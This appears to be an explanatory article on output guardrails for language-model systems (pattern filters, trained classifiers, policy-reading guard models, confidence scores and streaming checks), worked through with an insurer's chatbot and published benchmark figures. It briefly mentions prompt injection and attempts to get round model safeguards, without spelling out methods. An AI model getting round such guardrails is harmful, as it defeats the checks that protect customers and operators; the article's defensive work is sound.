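# Guardrails for language model outputs: filtering, redaction and confidence scoring built into the system

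## What is an output guardrail, and where can it sit?

An output guardrail is a software component that checks a language model's output and determines whether to release it, change it, withhold it or pass it to a person. Organisations add guardrails to customer chatbots, search assistants and programs that act on a user's behalf, because language models sometimes produce text that the organisation would not approve. A guardrail enforces the organisation's policy, which is a written statement of the outputs it forbids or requires. Some guardrails are filters, which look for text that breaks the policy. Others redact sensitive data, such as a name or an account number, by removing or replacing it. A guardrail may also score how likely an answer is to be correct or to comply with the policy, and the system then acts on that score.

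### How a model writes a reply

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for the Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred words takes more than three hundred steps. No step in this loop compares the text with the organisation's policy, so any restraint the model shows comes from training, which has made some continuations improbable.

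The choice usually involves chance, and Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even with the randomness turned down to zero. A company that tries a question before launch and likes the answer has learned something about the model, but it still doesn't know what answer the next customer will get to the same question. This is why there is interest in checking each reply as it comes.

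The "text so far" holds more than the user's question. It normally opens with a system prompt, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer. It may include retrieved documents, which are passages that a search system finds in a separate store and adds to the question so that the model can use facts absent from its training data. If the model works as an agent, taking actions as well as answering, the text can also include results from tools. The model writes a tool call, which names a program and the data to send it, and ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the text for the model to read.

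Suppose an insurer runs a customer assistant on its website, using a model it rents from another company. This arrangement is common, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that one company designs using another company's AI. Under the insurer's policy, the assistant may not promise that the insurer will pay a claim, and it may not reveal another customer's data.

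### Guardrails and trained refusals

The rented model already refuses some requests. After the initial training on raw text, developers usually train a model further on human preferences. People rank sample replies, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. A model can learn this way to refuse to help with a crime. The refusal is encoded in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so changing it means changing the model.

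A guardrail sits outside the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A filter on inputs or outputs is one such part, so an insurer that finds its assistant promising payouts can change the filter without changing the model. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a checker for agents' tool calls, argues for an external verifier because it needs no retraining and catches mistakes that the trained model still makes.

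The insurer should write "never promise payment" in the system prompt, but this instruction only makes a promise less likely. If the model writes one anyway, the instruction can't block the text.

Training is still necessary, because a trained refusal can cover requests that nobody thought to write a rule about, and a guardrail that uses a model to judge text makes errors of its own. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the January 2025 international safety report, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input designed to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time on models released up to July 2025. Developers have responded by layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, in the hope that one layer stops what another lets through.

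Two releases from 2023 largely shaped today's external checks. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that sits between the user and the model and applies rules that a developer can program. The toolkit works with several models. Two months later, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label a user's message or an assistant's reply as safe or unsafe according to a written list of categories.

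### One request, step by step

A customer who lives in a block of flats tells the insurer's assistant that water came through the kitchen ceiling on Sunday, and asks whether the insurer will pay for a new floor. The search system fetches the water-damage clause of the insurance contract. Because the addresses nearly match, it also fetches a claims handler's note about the neighbour upstairs, whose washing machine leaked. Without a guardrail, the model might break both rules in one sentence by answering that the insurer will pay, since the neighbour (whom it names) has already reported the leak.

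A check on the user's input would run first and find nothing, because the question is harmless. Input checks are useful in other cases, such as when a user tries to talk the assistant out of following its instructions. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, such a check can run before the main model starts, which avoids paying for a wasted run, or alongside it, which saves time.

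A check on the retrieved documents could compare the customer number on each document with that of the logged-in customer and drop the handler's note, so the model could not repeat the neighbour's name. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for NeMo Guardrails, treats retrieval as a separate stage alongside input, dialogue, tool calls and output, though checks on input and output are the most common.

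The assistant might also use a tool to look up the status of the claim. Microsoft's Foundry documentation separates the tool call (the action and data the agent proposes to send) from the tool response (the content that comes back). A check on the call can confirm that the claim number belongs to this customer. If the tool could approve payments, this check would matter most, because a filter on the reply would run after the money had been sent.

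During generation, a system can rule out any token that would break a prescribed form, so that a field for the claim's status can hold only "received", "under review" or "decided". Engineers call this structured decoding. A checker can also read the text as it is generated and cut it short, though this is harder when the customer is already reading the first half. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) lists structured decoding among the layers that industry has converged on, along with input moderation, routing by risk and output monitoring. The paper concludes that guardrails detect and mitigate problems but rarely guarantee safety.

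The output filter proper comes next, once the reply is finished. The checker can now read the whole sentence, including the promise and the neighbour's name. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for agents, puts its last enforcement point here, where a filter may still block a bad reply even though an attack has already influenced the agent. After this comes the release boundary, when the text reaches the reader and nobody can recall it.

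The last place a guardrail can sit is the stored log. LiteLLM, software that relays requests to language models, can send text to Microsoft's data-protection service for checking. LiteLLM's *Microsoft Purview Guardrail* lists three settings for when this happens, which are before the model call, after it, or for logging only. In the logging mode, the service receives both the prompt and the reply but never blocks anything. The insurer would learn that its assistant had named the neighbour only after the customer had seen the reply.

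A guardrail on one part of a system may not cover the other parts. On Microsoft's platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on the underlying model, so a check set up for the model but left out for the agent does not run. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, output guardrails run only on the agent that produces the final output. When one agent manages several others, the tool calls those agents make can therefore go unchecked, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

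### What a guardrail can do with a reply

| Action | In the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Pass | Send the reply as the model wrote it |
| Block | Send a fixed refusal in its place |
| Redact | Take out the neighbour's name and send the rest |
| Rewrite | Change "we will pay" to "a claims handler will decide" |
| Regenerate | Ask the model for a new reply, and check that one too |
| Send to another model | Give the question to a slower or more restricted model |
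| Escalate | Hold the reply until a member of staff has looked at it |

Products differ in which of these actions they offer. Microsoft lets a control on a model either annotate, which attaches a label and leaves the application to act on it, or annotate and block. For agents, only blocking is available. OpenAI describes escalation as pausing the run at a sensitive tool call. The application stores the run's state, and the same run resumes when a person approves or rejects the action, perhaps much later. This suits cancelling an order better than a chat in which someone is waiting for an answer.

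The right action depends on what is wrong. The insurer can remove the neighbour's name and still have a usable reply, but removing the promise would leave the customer's question unanswered, so in that case the insurer would do better to rewrite or regenerate the reply.

### False alarms and misses

A guardrail can go wrong in two ways. It can flag a reply that the policy permits, which is a false alarm, or pass one that the policy forbids, which is a miss.

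| | Guardrail flags the reply | Guardrail passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids the reply | Correct catch: "Yes, we will pay for the floor." | Miss: "Go ahead and order the new floor." |
| Policy permits the reply | False alarm: "We pay for water damage if the contract covers it." | Correct release: "A claims handler will look at the damage and decide." |

The examples in the table are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. "Go ahead and order the new floor" amounts to a promise, though it doesn't mention payment. The general statement about water damage contains "we pay" but isn't a promise to anyone in particular.

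The two errors affect different people in different ways. A miss may leave the insurer arguing with a customer who has already bought the floor. A false alarm sends a customer with a reasonable question to the telephone queue. A designer could eliminate misses by flagging everything, or false alarms by flagging nothing. Between those extremes, the designer accepts more of one error to reduce the other, usually by moving the threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another.

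### Two meanings of "after the fact"

An output filter checks text after the model has written it and before the reader sees it, whether the builders planned the filter as part of the system or someone added it to a finished one. People often describe output filters as acting "after the fact", which blurs the question of whether the check runs after the text reaches the reader with the question of whether it was added after the system was built.

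Builders plan a design-time safeguard into the system's structure before anyone uses it. For example, the insurer might let the assistant search its document store only under the logged-in customer's number, so that it can't retrieve the neighbour's note. An added safeguard is a filter put around a system that was designed without one, as when the insurer launches the assistant, reads the first complaints, and then puts a filter on the replies. After-release review means checking logs or complaints once the text has reached someone. It doesn't protect the customer at the moment of reading, but it may prompt the insurer to write and correct the promise, and it supplies examples for improving the filter.

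The same filter software can be a design-time safeguard in one company and an added one in another, depending on how much of the surrounding system is designed to work with the filter. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, illustrates the planning involved. The designers settle which safety decision the system has to make, when it can act on that decision, which component is responsible for it, and how the outcome affects later decisions.

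### Guard, in the Polish PLLuM models

Six Polish research institutions built PLLuM, a family of 18 open language models for Polish. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' safeguard, a proxy called Guard. Every request goes through Guard before it reaches the model, and every reply goes back through Guard before it reaches the user.

Guard first runs a detector that replaces personal data in prompts and replies with placeholders, covering names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and national identity numbers. It then applies its filters. A fast keyword and pattern engine blocks slurs and phrases known from attempts to get round a model's rules, and three classifiers, which the team trained on Polish text, check for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. If a check fails, Guard can return a fixed text or send the model an internal prompt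 to revise the offending passage, then rerun the checks on the new version before releasing it. Repair is possible only when Guard holds back the whole reply. In streaming mode, where the user sees the text piece by piece, Guard stops at the first violation and sends a refusal.

The consortium planned Guard as part of the project, so it is a design-time safeguard for PLLuM's own services. But Guard also accepts requests in the format OpenAI's servers use, so existing client programs can connect without code changes, and for their owners it is an added safeguard.

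An independent ethics board drew up a test of 1,600 items, 1,000 disallowed and 600 allowed, which the team never used for training. Kocoń and colleagues report a recall (the share of a class that the system sorts correctly) of 0.92 for adversarial prompts and 0.95 for neutral ones. If these groups correspond to the disallowed and allowed items, as the other figures suggest, Guard missed about 80 of the 1,000 disallowed items and wrongly flagged about 30 of the 600 allowed ones. On separate test sets, the detector for harmful content had a recall of 0.94 and the one for aggression only 0.68, though the aggression figure is rough because the published scores for aggression do not quite agree with one another.

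The mix of items in such a test makes a filter's flags look more reliable than they would be in use, because most real traffic is harmless. Suppose that one reply in a hundred is forbidden and the error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 replies, Guard would catch 92 of the 100 forbidden ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones, which is more than five false alarms for every catch.

As it stands, Guard's personal data detector might well remove the neighbour's name, but it could also remove the customer's own name because it looks for kinds of data without checking whose they are. Guard would probably let the promise through, since "Yes, we will pay for the floor" is not erotic, aggressive or harmful in the sense the classifiers learned. Guard lets an operator train a detector for a new kind of risk and switch it on without downtime, but the insurer would first have to define what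 counts as a promise.

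## How are an organisation's rules turned into a filter?

A new member of staff can follow the insurer's rule, "do not promise that a claim will be paid", but software needs it in another form. An engineer can write a pattern or a short program that looks for forbidden text. The insurer can buy or train a classifier that has learned to recognise certain kinds of harm from labelled examples. It can also give a guard model the written rule along with each reply, or describe the assistant's whole job and have the guard reject anything outside it. These methods differ in which rules they can express and how much work a rule change requires.

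### Patterns and code

A pattern describes a string of characters, so `we( will|'ll) pay` matches both "we will pay" and "we'll pay" wherever they occur. A filter built on this pattern is quick and always gives the same result for the same text. Code can also compare the reply with other data, so it can block a reply that contains someone else's claim number. When a rule has an exact form like this, there is little reason to use a more complex method.

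A promise can be worded in many ways, so the pattern catches "Yes, we will pay for the floor" but misses "The floor is on us". It also flags "I can't say whether we will pay", which is what the insurer wants the assistant to write. Adding phrases to the pattern fixes individual sentences but tends to create new false alarms. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the open-source safety group ROOST, similarly says that fixed rules handle keyword matches and similar conditions well but can struggle with satire, coded language and fine distinctions in a policy.

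### Classifiers trained on fixed categories

A classifier learns from examples, so nobody has to list the forbidden phrases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method. People collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The labellers follow the policy, but it is not part of the classifier's input, so the classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. It can recognise a threat that shares no phrase with any threat in its training data, and it is fast and cheap to run.

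The drawback is that training fixes the categories. Off-the-shelf guards cover harms that many companies worry about, such as violence or sexual content, but are unlikely to have a category for promises about insurance claims. The insurer would have to collect and label its own examples of promises and near-promises. If its lawyers later changed the rule, it would have to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier.

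Some guards allow limited adjustment. With the guard presented in *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), an operator can choose for each request which harm categories to check and how readily to flag them. A creative-writing site could switch off the category for political content while a bank left it on. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from the Qwen family, has a "controversial" label that an operator can treat as either safe or unsafe. Neither guard's settings can make it detect a kind of harm it did not learn in training.

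### Guard models that take the policy as input

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The model takes a policy and a text to judge, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. The verdict might be a bare 0 or 1, or a label with the number of the broken rule and a short explanation. The model is an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained on many policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. OpenAI wanted to teach the general skill of applying a policy, so that changing a rule would only mean editing the policy.

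Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is much smaller, at 3 billion parameters. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that each request contains an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the document to judge. The insurer's question could be "Does this reply promise that the insurer will pay the claim?" The model answers with a single token and writes no reasoning. According to its documentation, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, each call should carry one policy, so twenty separate rules need twenty calls. An operator can instead list several categories in the instruction and ask one broad question, but a "yes" then doesn't show which category the document fell under.

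Mistral wrote groups of easily confused policies to stop the model from just memorising a set of them. It then had a language model rewrite harmless text so that each new version broke one policy but not a similar one. In the insurer's case, the two policies might be a rule against promising payment and a rule against promising a date. "We will pay for the floor" breaks only the payment rule, and "You will have a decision by Friday" breaks only the date rule. A model that had only learned to spot promises would flag both sentences under both rules and be wrong half the time.

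### The policy-alignment score

A guard that answers "yes" or "no" also provides a score. The probability that a language model gives each token comes from a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more likely token. The scoring software keeps the logits for "yes" and "no" and ignores the others. If the question is whether the reply breaks the rule, the probability of a violation is

P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

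where z_yes and z_no are the two logits. The policy-alignment score, which estimates how likely the reply is to comply, is then P(no), or 1 − P(yes). If the question asks whether the reply *complies* with the rule, P(yes) is itself the policy-alignment score. Wang and Li use the same formula with the tokens "unsafe" and "safe".

Suppose the assistant writes "Claims like yours are usually paid within ten days", and the guard computes a logit of 1.2 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no". The exponentials are 3.32 and 4.48, so P(yes) is 3.32 / 7.80, or 0.43, and the policy-alignment score is 0.57. P(yes) depends only on the difference between the logits, so it is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.95 when the logit for "yes" is higher by 3.

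The verdict then depends on the threshold. Mistral's sample code flags anything with a P(yes) above 0.5, so this reply would pass. Wang and Li offer settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and at 0.3 the system would hold the same reply back.

The formula ignores every token except "yes" and "no", so it can overstate a guard's confidence. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 2%, "no" 1% and other words the remaining 97%, P(yes) would still be 0.67. Training a guard to answer only "yes" or "no" makes this unlikely. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the scores are calibrated, which would mean, for example, that 43 in 100 replies with a score of 0.43 really break the rule.

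### Three replies and two wordings

The table below applies the rule to three replies, using the earlier pattern and a guard model given two wordings of the question. The literal wording is "Does the reply promise that the claim will be paid?" The broader wording is "Would a reasonable customer conclude from the reply that the insurer will pay this claim?" The scores are invented to show how such a guard could behave.

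| Reply | Pattern | P(yes), literal wording | P(yes), broader wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, we will pay for your new floor." | Flags | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "Claims like yours are usually paid within ten days." | Passes | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| "You can order the new floor now. Just send us the receipt." | Passes | 0.18 | 0.88 |

Any method catches the outright promise. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the sentence on ten days, because it describes other people's claims. The sentence about the receipt never mentions payment, but an insurer has little reason to ask for the receipt unless it means to pay. Under the literal wording, "no" is a defensible answer for both. The broader wording is about what the customer would believe, and under it both replies cross a threshold of 0.5. For the ten-days reply, the logits might move to 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", which gives "yes" a probability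 of 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82.

The broader wording also brings new false alarms. A customer with a burst pipe who reads "Your contract covers burst pipes" may well conclude that the insurer will pay, yet the insurer has to be able to explain its own contracts. The rule therefore needs limits as well as reach. OpenAI's user guide recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for both verdicts, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which invite false alarms, and it suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Following that advice, the insurer might write:

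> A reply breaks this rule if it would lead a reasonable customer to believe that we have decided to pay this claim. A reply may explain what a contract covers if it says that a claims handler will decide. For example, "Order the floor and send us the receipt" breaks the rule, but "Your contract covers burst pipes. A claims handler will decide whether it covers this damage" does not.

In early tests, gpt-oss-safeguard worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it could give reasonable results at about 10,000. OpenAI also found that putting several policies in the same prompt caused "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". An insurer with thirty rules could put them all in one long prompt, which is cheaper to run than many short ones but may be less accurate.

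### A description of the assistant's job

A list of prohibitions doesn't cover requests that nobody anticipated. If a customer asks the insurer's assistant to write a poem or suggest a dose of painkillers, the rule about promises doesn't apply. *Persona Guardrail*, which engineers at Uber published in October 2026, uses both an allowlist, which describes the kinds of request and reply that belong to the assistant's job, and a blocklist, which describes attacks and other things the assistant must refuse. Both lists are written in ordinary language, and a language model uses them to label each message "allow" or "block".

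Uber's engineers use a language model to draft the allowlist. The model inspects the assistant's code, including its tools, prompts and data sources, and describes what the assistant can do. The engineers then run the guard on live traffic without letting it block anything, and add the legitimate requests that the draft left out.

They tested several versions on messages for four assistants, covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some out-of-scope messages were sensible requests meant for one of the other assistants, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. These are harder to catch than obvious nonsense.

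| What the guard received | Accuracy | Out-of-scope messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 85.7% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist, first version | 93.2% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised after reading its errors | 95.9% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

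The blocklist alone caught 87.2% of attacks, but it can't realistically name every topic outside banking. Combining the two lists let through 2.0% of forbidden messages, compared with 4.7% for the revised allowlist, but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked. *Persona Guardrail* concludes that the allowlist works best alone. That follows if the two kinds of error are about equally harmful, but a bank that fears misses far more than false alarms might still choose both lists. The test's labels come from the same allowlist that the guard uses, so the results show how well a model applies the list, not whether the list is good. Uber's engineers report that in production the system blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and lets through under 2% of forbidden ones.

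For the insurer, an allowlist of topics would stop the poem and the medical advice but not the promise, because replying about claims is part of the assistant's job. Uber's design has separate lists for requests and replies, so with that design the insurer could put promises of payment on the blocklist for replies.

### How accurately guards apply written policies

Models score fairly high on tests where they give one verdict on a familiar kind of harm. The score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall, which is high only when both are high. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 82.9%.

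Scores drop when the guard applies several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which each prompt held several policies, and an answer was correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The larger model was correct in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a single error makes the whole answer wrong. A guard that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

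In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what makes a policy hard to apply. They built 1,000 conversations in ten areas, such as privacy and fraud, and paired each one with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest has about 16 rules that a guard model can judge separately. The next adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The hardest has the same kind of structure but uses an invented vocabulary, so that the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The model has to name every broken rule and no others. The table shows the share of cases in which models available in June 2026 did this.

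| Guard | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In an invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An exact match is a strict standard when a conversation breaks about six rules on average. Zhang and colleagues also counted disagreements rule by rule. Of the rules that either GPT-5.5 or the answer key marked as broken, the two disagreed on about 10% at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the key, since language models wrote the test and voted on the labels. Human experts who checked a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels.

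The drop in gpt-oss-safeguard's score from 38.6% to 2.0% is harder to dismiss. The insurer's policy could easily contain this kind of exception, such as allowing the assistant to confirm payment once a claims handler has approved the claim. To apply it, the guard must detect that the reply breaks the basic rule, find the exception elsewhere in the policy, and check whether a handler has approved this claim. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model one rule at a time, with the relevant context, its score at this level rose to 42.3%. The model could evidently apply most of the rules but could not combine them. This suggests that the insurer should write each exception next to the rule it modifies and send both to the guard together. It would only have to sort the rules this way once.

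Models often matched a phrase without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had only quoted or rejected it. When a rule had exceptions, the common mistake was to apply one because a single phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A language model can therefore make a subtler version of the pattern's mistake with "I can't say whether we will pay".

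Guards trained for this task can do better, at least on tests that resemble their training data. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to check the record of an agent's actions against a supplied policy and list every rule the agent broke. They tested the models in September 2026 on 1,000 records, with policies of between 1 and 100 rules. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, correctly decided whether a record broke the policy in 89.5% of cases and gave the exact set of broken rules in 77.1%. It was nearly as accurate on policies of 51 to 100 rules, at 88.4%, and gave the exact set in 77.2% of those cases.

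The figure for exact sets includes the half of the records that break no rule, where a correct verdict of "no violation" counts as an exact match. The published error rates imply that the model handled 484 of these 500 compliant records correctly, which leaves 287 exact matches among the 500 records that did break a rule, or about 57%. On DynaBench, a public test with a different collection of custom rules, AdaGuard's accuracy fell to 76.8%, compared with 80.1% for DynaGuard, an older specialised guard, and 83.1% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2. An insurer's own rules will probably resemble those in DynaBench more than those in AdaGuard's training data.

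### Why a guard may ignore the policy

Pasting a new policy into the prompt of a guard trained on fixed categories may have almost no effect. When Feng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, the version with 8 billion parameters caught 6 of the 267 violations, or about 2%. DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", and neither an emoji nor a promise to pay for a floor belongs to any category of harm that Qwen3Guard learned.

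The cause is the training data. In most safety datasets, each text has one label that never changes. A model can get nearly all of these examples right by learning which kinds of text are unsafe, so training does not reward it for using the policy in its input. *SingGuard* (Bai, He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed labels.

Even guards built for custom policies may not base their verdicts on the rules they are given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this with conversations that broke a policy. They deleted only the broken rules from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard, a guard trained on custom policies, did so in only 36%. In a second test, the researchers reordered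 the rules, which should make no difference, and DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The insurer can run both tests on any guard it is considering without new labels.

SingGuard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, is an attempt to stop models from judging a text without using the policy. Its developers edit the policy, for example by widening a rule, adding an exemption or requiring stronger evidence, and then label the same text again. "We will pay for your new floor" would be unsafe under the insurer's basic rule but safe under a version that exempts approved claims. A model that looks only at the text must get one of the two examples wrong, so training pushes it to use the policy. The developers also vary the order, titles and wording of the rules, and add irrelevant rules as distractions.

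Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples. Its overall accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the improvement came from catching more violations. When a newly added rule forbade something that the standard categories allow, SingGuard caught 57% of the violations and Qwen3-VL-8B caught 38%. When the policy permitted something that the standard categories forbid, SingGuard scored 72.2%, slightly below Qwen3-VL-8B's 73.8%. Relabelling clearly helps, but the insurer could not rely solely on a guard that misses 43% of violations of a new rule.

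### Reasoning guards and trained classifiers

The main advantage of a reasoning guard is that the insurer can change a rule and enforce it within hours, without needing thousands of labelled examples of promises, which it is unlikely to have before launch. OpenAI recommends its reasoning guard for new, changing or subtle harms, and for cases where examples are scarce and speed matters less than a clear explanation. Uber's experience supports this advice. According to *Persona Guardrail*, a classifier trained on examples from particular assistants worked well for those assistants but became less accurate with new ones, or when an assistant's job changed.

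A reasoning guard also explains its verdicts, which helps a reviewer see which clause a reply broke, but the explanation may be wrong. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that don't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. Feng and colleagues rewarded their models for correct verdicts without checking whether the accompanying analysis was true. A reviewer can more safely treat the explanation as a suggestion of where to look than as evidence of how the guard reached its verdict.

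OpenAI makes the strongest argument for trained classifiers, even though it has an interest in recommending its own reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard. It says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for complex risks, but it publishes no figures for this comparison. It also acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to run easily on everything a large platform handles.

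Much of that time goes into writing out the reasoning, but a guard can take a policy as input without doing so. SingGuard can work either way, so the two methods can be compared within one system. On the test with changing policies, it scored 72.0% when it answered directly and 74.2% when it reasoned first, but reasoning raised the time per item from 0.43 seconds to 7.28. On standard tests of text replies, reasoning brought no improvement. Bai and colleagues also offer a hybrid mode, which answers directly when confidence in the first verdict is high enough and reasons otherwise. It scored 73.8% and took 0.67 seconds.

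Shieldstral's results also weigh against routine reasoning. It is a fraction of the size of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and produces one token. In Mistral's comparison on six tests of model replies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored higher on four, by no more than about two points, and Shieldstral scored higher on the other two, once by twelve points. These tests cover familiar harms, though, so they are weak evidence of how well Shieldstral would judge promises about insurance claims.

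Extra reasoning seems worthwhile when rules interact. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, using a score that gives credit for near matches. The higher effort made little difference when the rules were separate, but it raised the score by 5.5 points when there were exceptions and conditions, and by 14.5 points when the vocabulary was invented as well.

A guard may be able to keep some of this benefit while taking less time. The guard that Li and colleagues built does its intermediate reasoning in ten internal vectors, which it never turns into words, and writes only the verdict and the numbers of the broken rules. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on their policy tests and ran about eleven times as fast as a model of the same size that reasons in writing. A reviewer can see which rules the guard cited but can't read the reasoning that led to the verdict.

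For the insurer, the choice depends largely on how much labelled data it has. On launch day it has a written rule and almost no examples, so the practical option is a guard that takes the policy as input, with code for anything with an exact form, such as a claim number. Each time a member of staff confirms or overturns a verdict, the insurer gains a labelled example. If the rule stays the same for long enough, the insurer can train a classifier on those examples and keep the slower guard for rules that are new or full of exceptions. OpenAI already combines the two in some areas, where small classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner examines.

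## How can a filter stop text before the reader sees it?

Chat assistants usually stream their replies, showing each piece while the model writes the next. Streaming shortens the reader's wait, but each piece crosses the release boundary separately. The insurer's assistant might send "Yes, we will", then "pay for", then "the floor". A filter that correctly identifies the promise only after the last piece is released has still failed. The software may be able to clear the screen afterwards, but the customer has already read the promise.

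Some commercial filters allow this failure so that text reaches the reader sooner. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode in Amazon's guardrail service, which sends each chunk to the reader as soon as it is available and runs the checks in the background. When a check finds a violation, the service blocks the chunks that follow, but the earlier ones have already been sent. The service can't mask sensitive data in this mode.

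Holding text back causes a noticeable delay. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, describes replies from OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud that arrive slowly and "in big chunks". According to the page, some users reported fixing this by switching the output filter from its default mode to an asynchronous one. That change also removes the check before release.

### Tokens, sentences or the whole reply

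A designer must decide how much text the filter reads before each verdict. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares checks after every token, after every sentence and at the end of the reply. Its average test reply has 160 tokens in 16 short sentences or clauses, and one call to its guard takes 36 milliseconds. The table applies these figures to a model that writes 40 tokens a second. For the token-level check, it instead assumes a decision time of under 10 milliseconds, which *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports for guards built to work on single tokens.

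| Check after | Guard calls | Wait for the first words | Text the guard can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 160 | About 0.03 seconds | The reply so far, often ending mid-sentence |
| Every sentence | 16 | 0.29 seconds | The reply up to the end of a sentence |
| The whole reply | 1 | 4.04 seconds | Everything |

Many of the insurer's customers would tolerate a four-second wait, which would let the guard consider a condition in the last sentence. But the wait grows with the length of the reply, and at 1,600 tokens the customer would look at an empty box for 40 seconds.

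When a guard checks each sentence, the delay depends largely on whether the model keeps writing during the check. If the model pauses after each sentence, the 16 calls add 576 milliseconds to the reply. Yu and colleagues let the model write the next sentence into a hidden buffer while the guard checks the previous one. At 40 tokens a second, ten tokens take 250 milliseconds to write, so the guard always finishes first and only the final call adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model can finish a sentence before the guard has checked the previous one, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures come from a simulation with a fixed time per call, so they exclude any time spent queuing for a busy guard.

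Each of the 160 calls of a token-level guard takes less computation than a check by an ordinary guard, which has to reread the whole reply every time. The token-level guard keeps its earlier computations and processes only the new token.

### Withholding the piece that completes a pattern

When patterns can express a rule, a filter can determine exactly whether text breaks it before releasing the text. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes such a filter for Bee, a commercial assistant. Its policy is an ordered list of forbidden pairs of patterns, and a reply breaks the policy once both patterns in a pair have appeared anywhere in it. When a chunk of the reply arrives, the filter adds it to the text so far and checks the pairs. It releases the chunk if no pair is complete; otherwise, it withholds the chunk and ends the stream. If several pairs become complete at once,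 it reports the one listed first.

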